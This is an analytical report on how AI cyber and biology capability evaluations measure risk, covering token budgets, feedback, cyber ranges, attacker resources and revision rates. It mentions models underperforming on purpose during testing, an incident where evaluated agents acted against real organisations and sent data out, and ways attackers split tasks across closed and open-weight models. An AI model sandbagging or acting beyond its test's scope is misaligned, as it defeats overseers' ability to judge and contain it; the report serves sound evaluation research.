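A larger token budget also raises estimates of how long agents can work on their own. AISI uses a stricter version of METR's time horizon, requiring the model to complete the tasks 80% of the time instead of half. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, or about seven times as long with twenty times the tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

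A fixed token limit lowers performance most on long tasks because they need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking puzzles. Roughly, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

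Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model may benefit from a bigger budget. The task may be bigger and so need more tokens, just as it would take a person more hours. Or the model may spend more tokens for each hour of human work it replaces, which usually brings diminishing returns. If an attack that would take a human 10 hours uses ten times as many tokens as a one-hour attack, the model's cost relative to a human hacker's stays the same. But an evaluator who stops both attacks at 2.5 million tokens gives the longer one a tenth as many tokens per hour of human work.

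The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller.

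The 14-hour figure is shaky. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the longest puzzle in the set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI added longer puzzles before July, the figure extrapolates beyond anything it tested. Experts also estimated the human times for almost two-thirds of the puzzles, because nobody had timed a person solving them. There is much better evidence that the horizon grows substantially with the budget than there is for its exact length.

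### Why a curve flattens

A success curve can level off because the model has reached its limit, because the protocol keeps it from using more tokens well, or because the test has no hard tasks left. A plateau alone therefore doesn't show that evaluators have found the most a model can do.

On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both stopped improving before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested on the range, levelled off at a low level, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview levelled off close to the end of the attack, where it had little left to gain.

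SWE-Bench Pro shows how a protocol can produce a flat curve. With oracle feedback, 31% of attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% used up the 30 million tokens. Most failed attempts never used the extra 14 million tokens, so the gain of 0.3 points is weak evidence of what that much more real work would add. When the model got stuck, someone who wanted the task done could suggest another approach or start again.

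Splitting a computing budget across several fresh attempts can raise scores a lot. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where longer attempts had added almost nothing.

The HealthBench result probably overstates the benefit, because the grading model was unreliable and the best of ten attempts is more likely to be one that it scored too high. The researchers argue that the grader's errors cancel out, since it scored answers too high about as often as too low, but they cancel out only in an average. Grading errors cannot explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, because the grader there accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check.

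Splitting the budget helped much less on the other three benchmarks, where each attempt needs many steps. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts of 1 million tokens than with one of 10 million.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, looked for the point at which a fresh start becomes the better use of tokens. They ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster code, where every submission gets a score. As a yardstick they used a simple fact about independent attempts. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins 10 times out of 11. On the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, that is a lead of exactly 400 points. More generally, the best of n attempts leads the best of m by

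400 × log₁₀(n/m)

An agent that gains less than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens would therefore gain more from independent attempts than from continuing its work. Several agents beat this rate early on, but all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. In one packing puzzle, gains fell below this rate at 38 million tokens. Three separate sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which means they would win about 82% of the time. They also beat ten short sessions.

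In programming contests that lasted up to two weeks, the best human contestants kept improving for days, and in one contest they overtook agents that had levelled off, so better solutions were still possible. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and finds it harder to abandon as it goes on. These were optimisation problems, so nobody knows whether agents would level off at a similar point in a cyberattack. But an evaluator who sees a long attempt stall should at least try several new ones before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

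A test with no hard tasks left also produces a flat curve, near 100%. AISI's hacking puzzles had nearly reached that stage by May 2026. Even with 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit.

AISI kept the limit for its time horizon estimates anyway, because without it models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. The limit makes the tasks harder, so evaluators can still use the test to rank models and compare them with earlier ones. This is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a deliberately lowered score is a bad basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous. AISI itself says that the limit understates what the models can do.

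Other tests have the same problem. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents from the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company had dismissed them as useless. Harder replacements may not last long either, since two OpenAI models have already solved Zero Energy, the most difficult range AISI had built (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

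The height of the curve usually shows whether a test has run out of hard tasks. It is harder to tell whether the model or the protocol is limiting the score. If a new scaffold or a fresh start raises the score, the protocol was limiting it. If nothing the evaluators try raises it, the model may have reached its limit, or they may not have found the right change yet.

### Does oracle feedback flatter the model?

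A critic could object that nobody tells a real attacker whether an answer is right. With oracle feedback and 999 submissions, a model can keep guessing until it succeeds, so the result may reflect repeated guessing more than ability. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

The objection is partly right about Humanity's Last Exam. Between the first submission and the best result, repeated answers added 25 points with oracle feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded. As the table shows, a larger budget added almost as much on FrontierMath without feedback as with it.

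However, the attempts without feedback still had some help, because the researchers counted an attempt as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Someone using the model would not know which submission to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. In a small trial, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

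Choosing a good answer gets harder as the number of answers grows. METR cites research in which voting and trained judges stopped improving results after several hundred attempts in fields where answers couldn't be checked automatically. When a program could check the answers, the share of problems solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew about 10,000-fold.

Oracle feedback is fairly realistic for many cyberattacks. An attacker who tries a stolen password sees whether it works, and one who runs an exploit sees whether it gives control of the machine. The model can often detect these results itself and correct its next step. But all of AISI's hacking runs included oracle feedback, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement up to 50 million tokens would remain without it.

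The puzzles also leave out the risk that failed attempts on a real network will alert the defenders, who can then block the attacker long before the token budget runs out. The Last Ones is a small, undefended network, so a long series of attempts is more useful there than it would be against a well-guarded company. An attacker who can copy the target software and test an exploit in private avoids this problem, and the generous protocol is close to the real conditions for that attacker.

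Feedback in biology is usually slower and less certain. Suppose a model offers 13 explanations for a failed laboratory procedure, one of which is correct. If each takes two weeks to test in a laboratory, testing them one at a time could take half a year, and an experiment can fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The list would be nearly as useful as the answer if a person could test each explanation by running a program for a minute.

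None of the seven benchmarks tests laboratory work, so the large gains in hacking and mathematics do not carry over to biological weapons. AISI says that more computing helps little where feedback is weak or absent, and gives HealthBench as an example of a test where models stopped improving early. But missing feedback cannot fully explain the HealthBench result, because in half of the attempts the model learned its score after every answer, and the larger budget still added only half a point. The score did not show which of the doctors' criteria the answer had missed, and some questions may require knowledge that more thinking cannot supply.

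## What can determined actors do that evaluators cannot, and the reverse?

Computing time is only one of the resources that affect how much people can get out of a model, and evaluators have some resources that attackers lack. An evaluation can therefore overestimate what a hobbyist could do with a model and underestimate what an intelligence agency could do with it.

The table compares evaluators with three rough types of actor. A novice works alone, with little training and a few hundred dollars. A criminal group has some skilled members and can spend tens of thousands of dollars or more on an attack it expects to profit from. A state has teams of specialists and can spend millions.

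| Resource | Evaluators | Novice | Criminal group | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Limited before release, with retests possible later | As long as the model is available | As long as the model is available | Years, for a priority |
| People | A team, sometimes with contractors | One, but there are many novices | A few to dozens | Hundreds if necessary |
| Expertise | High | Low | Often high in hacking, usually low in biology | High in most fields, and partly secret |
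| Money | Thousands to millions of dollars | Hundreds | Tens of thousands or more | Millions |
| Real systems to attack | Only with permission | Any, at the risk of arrest | Any, at the risk of arrest | Any, with little risk of arrest |
| Access to models | Often a version without refusals; the developer's own testers also have the weights | Public versions and open-weight models | Public versions and open-weight models | The same, and possibly stolen weights |
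| Combining models | Usually test one at a time | Any they can get | Any they can get | Any, including its own |

### Where attackers have the advantage

People who want to misuse a model can keep trying for as long as they have access to it. Evaluators do much of their work before release, and new techniques appear after they have finished.

Attackers may also be more numerous. Suppose that anyone who experiments with a model has a 1% chance of discovering a method that makes it much more dangerous, independently of everyone else. A team of 100 evaluators would discover the method with a probability of

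1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

whereas 1,000 outsiders would almost certainly discover it. If one of them published it, the other 999 could use it too.

Attackers can also combine models. Suppose model A completes the first half of an attack 90% of the time and the second half 10% of the time, and model B does the reverse. If the two halves are independent, each model completes the whole attack only 9% of the time. Someone who used A for the first half and B for the second would succeed 81% of the time, and an evaluator who tested each model separately would miss this. An attacker can also give a closed model only the harmless-looking parts, such as debugging a network tool, and leave the rest to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

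### Which actors can evaluators outdo?

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, who lack money and training, but might not match states. Evaluators would struggle to know how far behind a state they are, because states' most advanced capabilities are classified.

However, a state may have little reason to try. If it already employs good hackers, a model that is worse at hacking adds little. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to change once models can do things that people can't, or can automate attacks on a scale people can't manage. A state would then have good reason to invest heavily in elicitation.

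Criminal groups fall somewhere in between, probably depending on the field. Some are as skilled at hacking as the people who test models, and many could afford AISI's average cost of $10 per attempt at a hacking puzzle. In biology, most would first have to find scientists willing to help them.

Much of the evaluators' advantage comes from their access to fine-tuning and to versions of the model without refusals. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a developer who relies on this advantage also has to keep the weights from being stolen, because anyone who has them has nearly the same access as the evaluators. In 2024, they cited expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of leading models.

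### Standing in for an adversary

A model's failure on a test can still be good evidence about what a particular group of people will achieve with it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when this is the case and distinguishes two purposes of elicitation.

In human-bounding elicitation, testers stand in for a human adversary to estimate the most that adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. If the testers are at least as capable as the adversary and they fail, the adversary will probably fail too.

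Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists. They can't compete with everyone who works on open-source AI, but they don't need to, because they can read the same published methods as the terrorists. The developer has to repeat the test as those methods improve.

This argument is convincing for lone terrorists, but it fails for a state with a secret method, because the contractors can't read about that method. It is also weaker for open-weight models, because the developer can repeat the test but cannot withdraw the model if the result is worse.

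Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what a model might do in real use but did not do in testing, for instance because it underperformed on purpose. A larger red team does not solve this problem. Developers can try to remove the underperformance by fine-tuning the model on dangerous tasks, but they have few such tasks. In another of Redwood's examples, a developer has ten tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model hides its ability on only one of the test tasks, the training may never affect that behaviour.

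Training on human demonstrations could also make a model perform worse, because the model's best strategy may not be one that a person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did.

A developer can therefore have good evidence that terrorists could not misuse a model but poor evidence about how the model will behave on its own.

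### Why evaluators cannot test everything

Unlike attackers, evaluators have to care whether they damage real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests because of an incident that came from a single hacking challenge, which it ran 122 times with several models and with some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

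Before resuming the tests, AISI tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designed the tasks. The pause lasted until about the end of September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during it.

These precautions are sensible, but they take away resources that an attacker has. An agent without internet access cannot look up the manual for an unfamiliar program, download a tool, search for leaked passwords or send an employee a fraudulent email. Some of the most common ways into a company are therefore difficult to include in a test. How much this lowers scores probably varies by task, and in AISI's hardest test the models succeeded without internet access.

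### Zero Energy

A cyber range can be so easy that completing it is little evidence of what a model could do against a real company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no defenders, a deliberately planted route through it, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that the attacker could already access.

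AISI built Zero Energy to be harder. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems for managing users and computers, one each for the company's offices, administration and research. The defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitors individual computers for attacks, and a dedicated machine for administrators. This time, AISI did not plant a route for the models to find.

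The models started with a machine connected to the network but no passwords. They had to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password. AISI gave them the goal but no guidance on how to reach it.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
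| GPT-5.6 Sol | No successes | – | – |

A fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the widely quoted time of 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, came from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, not a typical one.

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence that the model can reliably solve this range. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have had only a 5% chance of succeeding every time:

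0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". Experts can thus underestimate models even when they are trying to build a test that models can't pass.

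### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

Part of the models' success was due to an error in the range's router, which let them send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge. They still had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold that a real attacker would have had to gain. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks starting outside the network separately from those starting inside it.

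It also helped that the systems lacked the latest security updates and that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. After the tests, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already begun to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considered higher risk.

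Zero Energy also had only automatic protection, with no person or AI system to investigate alerts or shut the attacker out. The goal was also narrow and clear. A criminal would still have to work out which files were valuable, copy them unnoticed and turn them into money.

The range was in some ways harder to attack than a real network. Most companies are larger, use cloud services, and have employees an attacker can deceive and old systems nobody maintains, all of which offer more ways in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports what the models achieved without human help. Skilled human steering, a better scaffold, or a larger budget might have produced better results. AISI therefore regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

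The newer models were much better at attacking the range, and none of its weaknesses as a simulation of real networks can easily explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed the same test, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

### How much do defenders matter?

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these differences, because a range without them doesn't measure how likely an attack is to be noticed and stopped. If an attack requires 100 actions and each has a 2% chance of leading someone to notice and stop it, the attack succeeds only 13% of the time. If a stealthier attacker reduces that chance to 0.2%, the attack succeeds 82% of the time.

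Models were not stealthy in early 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the NCSC's finding in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of ranges published in June, also found that models left warning signs when they faced defences. Stealth may also be improving more slowly than other skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, up from 51%.

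Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but AISI soon reported that every attempt succeeded against a network it also called hardened. The two used different targets, so both results can be right. But someone who read only Irregular's evaluation would have had less reason to expect the outcome of Zero Energy.

Real defenders vary greatly in how well they respond to intrusions. CISA's red team, a group of human hackers who test organisations for the US government, got into the networks of both a water facility and a government organisation. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the water facility quickly noticed the intrusion and isolated it. The government organisation's systems raised alerts, but its staff failed to act on them. A test without defenders may be fairly realistic for an organisation like that one.

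A spy who needs the secrets of one well-guarded company has to get past that company's defenders. A criminal group that wants a ransom can attack 100 companies and, at the 13% success rate in the example, break into about 13 of them. Leaving defenders out of an evaluation therefore exaggerates the threat from the spy more than the threat from the criminals.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, a model can answer written questions well without enabling the person who asked them to do the laboratory work. To measure how much models help in practice, researchers have to watch people use them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

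This is better evidence about novices than a model's score on a written test, because it includes practical difficulties that the test leaves out. Evaluators who had inferred from written answers that these models would greatly help a beginner in the laboratory would have overestimated the danger.

However, the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit. If half of the participants had AI help and 30% of the others completed a given task, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to about 52% with AI help, but only about a 25% chance of detecting an increase to 40%.

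The models are also well over a year old, and the trial tested novices rather than the well-funded experts in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. It therefore cannot settle whether experts would gain more or less than novices do. Skilled scientists can already do the laboratory work, and they might gain more from a model's advice on a problem that none of them had seen before. But they might gain less, because they already know most of what the model could tell them.

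### Were Claude Mythos Preview's abilities overstated?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected companies to secure their software. Sceptics accused the company of exaggeration, noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin gave the sceptics about a 50% chance of being right, although he had made an early video warning about the model.

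Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and came to different conclusions about exploiting known flaws than about finding new ones.

Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum, so no difference could appear.

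Some of these benchmarks are easier than real attacks. ExploitGym, for example, switches off standard protections and specifies which flaw to use. That could inflate every model's score, but it does little to explain why Mythos Preview outscored the others under the same conditions.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 prominent organisations with access to the model were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

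The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it reported five problems. One was a real flaw of low severity, and the other four were false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

AISLE's result does not prove that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than discovering it in millions of lines of code. But nobody had spent $100 million on finding out what earlier models could do. If those models could have found many of the same flaws for that money, people had underestimated them and therefore overestimated the new model's advantage.

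Mythos Preview may also have changed who can find flaws. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a person who said the model found more with a weaker prompt than its predecessors, which had needed detailed instructions. That saves a skilled attacker some work, but it could allow a novice who couldn't have written those instructions to succeed.

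Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just hype. It expected that if these abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

Tests run without safeguards overstate what most people can do with a closed model, but only until an open-weight model becomes as capable. Anyone can then remove that model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

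AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the July estimate had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

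Epoch AI found a similar delay using a different measure, its index of cyber benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

By the summer, open-weight models were capable enough to attack easier targets. In July, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers an earlier Moonshot model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses that assessment and concludes that open-weight models, like closed ones, can now break into a weakly defended company network by themselves.

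If the delay stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, would appear between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and the delay could change again, as it did in 2025 and 2026. If it holds, evaluators who test a closed model without safeguards are also estimating what a criminal group may be able to do about half a year later with an open-weight model and no safeguards.

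Such a group would not need much money for some attacks on real software. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the update reaches users, so attackers can study it, as Ivanti's attackers probably studied the February patch. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get each victim to click once before the update arrived.

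## How often are published findings revised, and in which direction?

In December, AISI rechecked its July estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and the estimate had broadly held. If evaluators rechecked all their findings, we could count how many changed and in which direction. If far more were revised up than down, that would suggest that first judgments tend to be too low. Nobody seems to have published such a count for software flaws or AI models, but there is partial evidence for both.

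### Defining the rate

A revision rate is the share of published findings that change within a stated period. Upward and downward changes need separate counts:

upward rate = findings raised within T days of publication / N

downward rate = findings lowered within T days of publication / N

Here N is the number of findings that have been public for at least T days. It excludes newer findings because they have not yet had the full T days to change.

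Anyone counting revisions also has to decide how large a change must be to count. On the CVSS scale for software vulnerabilities, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high. Counting only changes of label would include a move from 6.9 to 7.0 but miss a much larger one from 7.0 to 8.9.

The choice of period can matter even more. Suppose a database publishes 1,000 ratings on the same day, and they change as follows.

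| Time since publication | Raised so far | Lowered so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 10 | 15 |
| One year | 40 | 25 |
| Three years | 70 | 30 |

Within 30 days, 2.5% of the ratings had changed, mostly downward. After three years, 10% had changed, mostly upward. A study that stopped after 30 days would therefore miss three-quarters of the revisions and get the overall direction wrong. One possible reason is that a second look is enough to lower a rating, while raising one usually requires a working exploit. OpenSSL's developers lowered their rating within a week, whereas F5 took more than five months to raise its own.

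A revision rate can be low even if the first ratings were inaccurate. For example, Microsoft's policy is not to revise its exploitability ratings after the first month, so its revision rate after that is zero whatever attackers do.

### How often do software records change?

The US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes a changelog for every CVE (a catalogued security vulnerability), according to its *CVE FAQs*. Anyone could use these changelogs to count how often severity scores rise and fall, but the available studies measure other kinds of change.

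RogoLabs' *CVE Update Analysis Report* covers 318,228 CVE records. About 95% had changed at some point, but only 15.8% of those were last updated within 30 days of publication. The median delay was 3.5 years. These figures may overstate how much a short study would miss, because the report counts any edit to a record, not just a new severity score. It also measures the delay to each record's latest update, so a record corrected after a week and edited again three years later counts as a three-year delay.

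Khanmohammadi and Khoury (2023), in *Half-Day Vulnerabilities*, downloaded the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) every night from June to August 2021. Of 14,896 flaws, 35% first appeared without a severity score. NVD added a score to 69% of these during the study, after an average of about 12 days. The true average delay was longer, because this figure excludes flaws still unscored when the study ended.

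The 3,612 scores that NVD added that summer filled blanks, so they are not revisions. A careless count of changes would include them even if no analyst had changed their mind about any flaw.

Future counts will be harder to interpret. In April 2026, NIST, which runs NVD, stopped routinely adding its own severity score to flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored (NIST, 2026). It also stopped re-analysing every modified record, and now does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis. NVD's revision rate could therefore fall without its scores becoming more accurate.

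### How often do two raters disagree?

More than 450 organisations, including many software vendors, can issue CVE numbers, and they often score the flaws themselves. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared their scores with those in NIST's National Vulnerability Database. The two scores conflicted for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 flaws that had both. An older count by the security company VulnCheck, reported in Cybersecurity Help's *Conflicting vulnerability scores can affect patch prioritization, researchers warn*, found that NIST's score conflicted with the vendor's for 56% of nearly 25,000 flaws.

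It is less clear who scores higher. Zhang and colleagues' regression puts a typical vendor's score 0.2 or 0.3 points below NVD's, once its constant of about −1.5 points, which applies to everyone, is added. They report that vendors who disagree with NVD tend to score flaws about 1.2 points above it, but that number leaves out the constant and compares vendors with other kinds of organisation. The same calculation puts the scores of security researchers who issue CVE numbers about two points below NVD's.

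NVD's analysts suggested that their scores are higher because they may have to assume the worst case when a description lacks key information. Vendors know more about their own products but may also have reasons to prefer a low score.

The odds of disagreeing with NVD about attack complexity were about four times as high for vendors as for other organisations. Ivanti and the government's analysts differed on this same question.

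Some disagreements over a flaw's severity are legitimate. A company that distributes Linux with an extra security feature switched on can reasonably score a flaw lower than the developers of the original program do. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with the same description, type of weakness and affected product, and Microsoft had rated the flaws differently in 75 of them. Some of these may be different flaws that Microsoft described with the same template, so the differing ratings don't necessarily mean that Microsoft contradicted itself.

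### Do raters agree with themselves?

A rating can change even when nobody has learned anything new. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS to rate several flaws from written descriptions. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 gave a different severity the second time.

That figure counts people, each of whom had two chances to change a rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 67 stayed the same, 27 rose and 24 fell, so 43% changed. If each rating changes independently with that probability, the share of people who change at least one is

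1 − (67/118)² ≈ 68%

which matches the result.

Two of the four repeated items were minor weaknesses that some participants did not consider vulnerabilities, such as a server that reveals which software it runs. Leaving these out makes little difference, since 25 of the other 59 ratings changed. Published scores may be more consistent than these ratings, because 55% of those surveyed said that colleagues always or often reviewed their scores.

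Wunder and colleagues observed ratings going up about as often as down. Random inconsistency can still make most revisions go in one direction if people recheck only some of the ratings. Suppose that 100 flaws all deserve a medium rating, but that raters choose low 20% of the time, medium 60% and high 20%. Someone who rechecks only the 20 flaws rated low will, on average, raise 16 of them and lower none. The raters would seem to underestimate flaws habitually, although they had rated just as many too high. The same could happen in AI if outsiders retest only the models that a developer has called safe.

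### The second Log4j flaw

Other ratings change because someone finds a better attack. Many Java programs use a component called Log4j to keep records of what they do. In December 2021, its developers at the Apache Software Foundation released a fix for Log4Shell, a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10. The fix was incomplete, and the remaining flaw received the identifier CVE-2021-45046. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-45046* (2021), a Spanish government record, gives its publication date as 14 December.

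Apache first described the new flaw as denial of service and scored its severity at 3.7. It raised the score to 9.0 on 16 December, according to Wechsler and Avraham of the security company Mend. Apache explained that security experts had found further exploits, which could leak information or run an attacker's commands. Remote code execution worked only in some environments and with non-default settings, but people had demonstrated it on macOS and three versions of Linux.

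Apache rated the attack complexity as high in both scores, but it had initially underestimated the harm. It first assumed that an attacker could cause only a minor disruption, and later that they could read data, alter it and shut the system down. F5 made a similar mistake when it mistook a flaw in its own product for a denial-of-service bug.

Apache's low rating lasted only two days, far less than F5's, probably in large part because Log4Shell had security researchers everywhere examining Log4j. Even with that attention, NIST was slower to raise its rating. SolarWinds' *JNDI Lookup Functionality Associated with Log4j Vulnerability* dates NIST's upgrade to 21 December, so a study of revisions within five days would have counted this one in Apache's records but missed it in NIST's.

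### AI results measured again

An AI result counts as revised only if someone measures the same model again. The table lists results that meet this condition. The times in minutes and hours are time horizons, at 50% reliability for METR and 80% for AISI.

| Model and test | First result | Later result | Time between | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, METR's tasks | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 6 months | Tasks and test software |
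| o3, METR's tasks | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 9 months | Tasks and test software |
| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's tasks | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 6 weeks | Tasks and test software |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), METR's tasks | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 10 months | Tasks and test software |
| Recent models, METR's tasks | Horizons published before March 2026 | Up to 20% lower | 11 days for the newest models | Correction of a statistical mistake |
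| A recent model, AISI's hacking tasks | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours | None (same study) | Token budget |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows (Naptime) | 5% | 71% | Less than a year | Scaffold |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 51% | 93% | None (same study) | Scaffold |

The two rows marked "same study" show how far one model's result can move, though they are not revisions of an earlier publication. The largest increases come from researchers who set out to get more from a model and would have had less reason to publish if they had failed. METR's re-estimates went in both directions. They are less selective, because METR reran models on a new set of tasks whatever the result.

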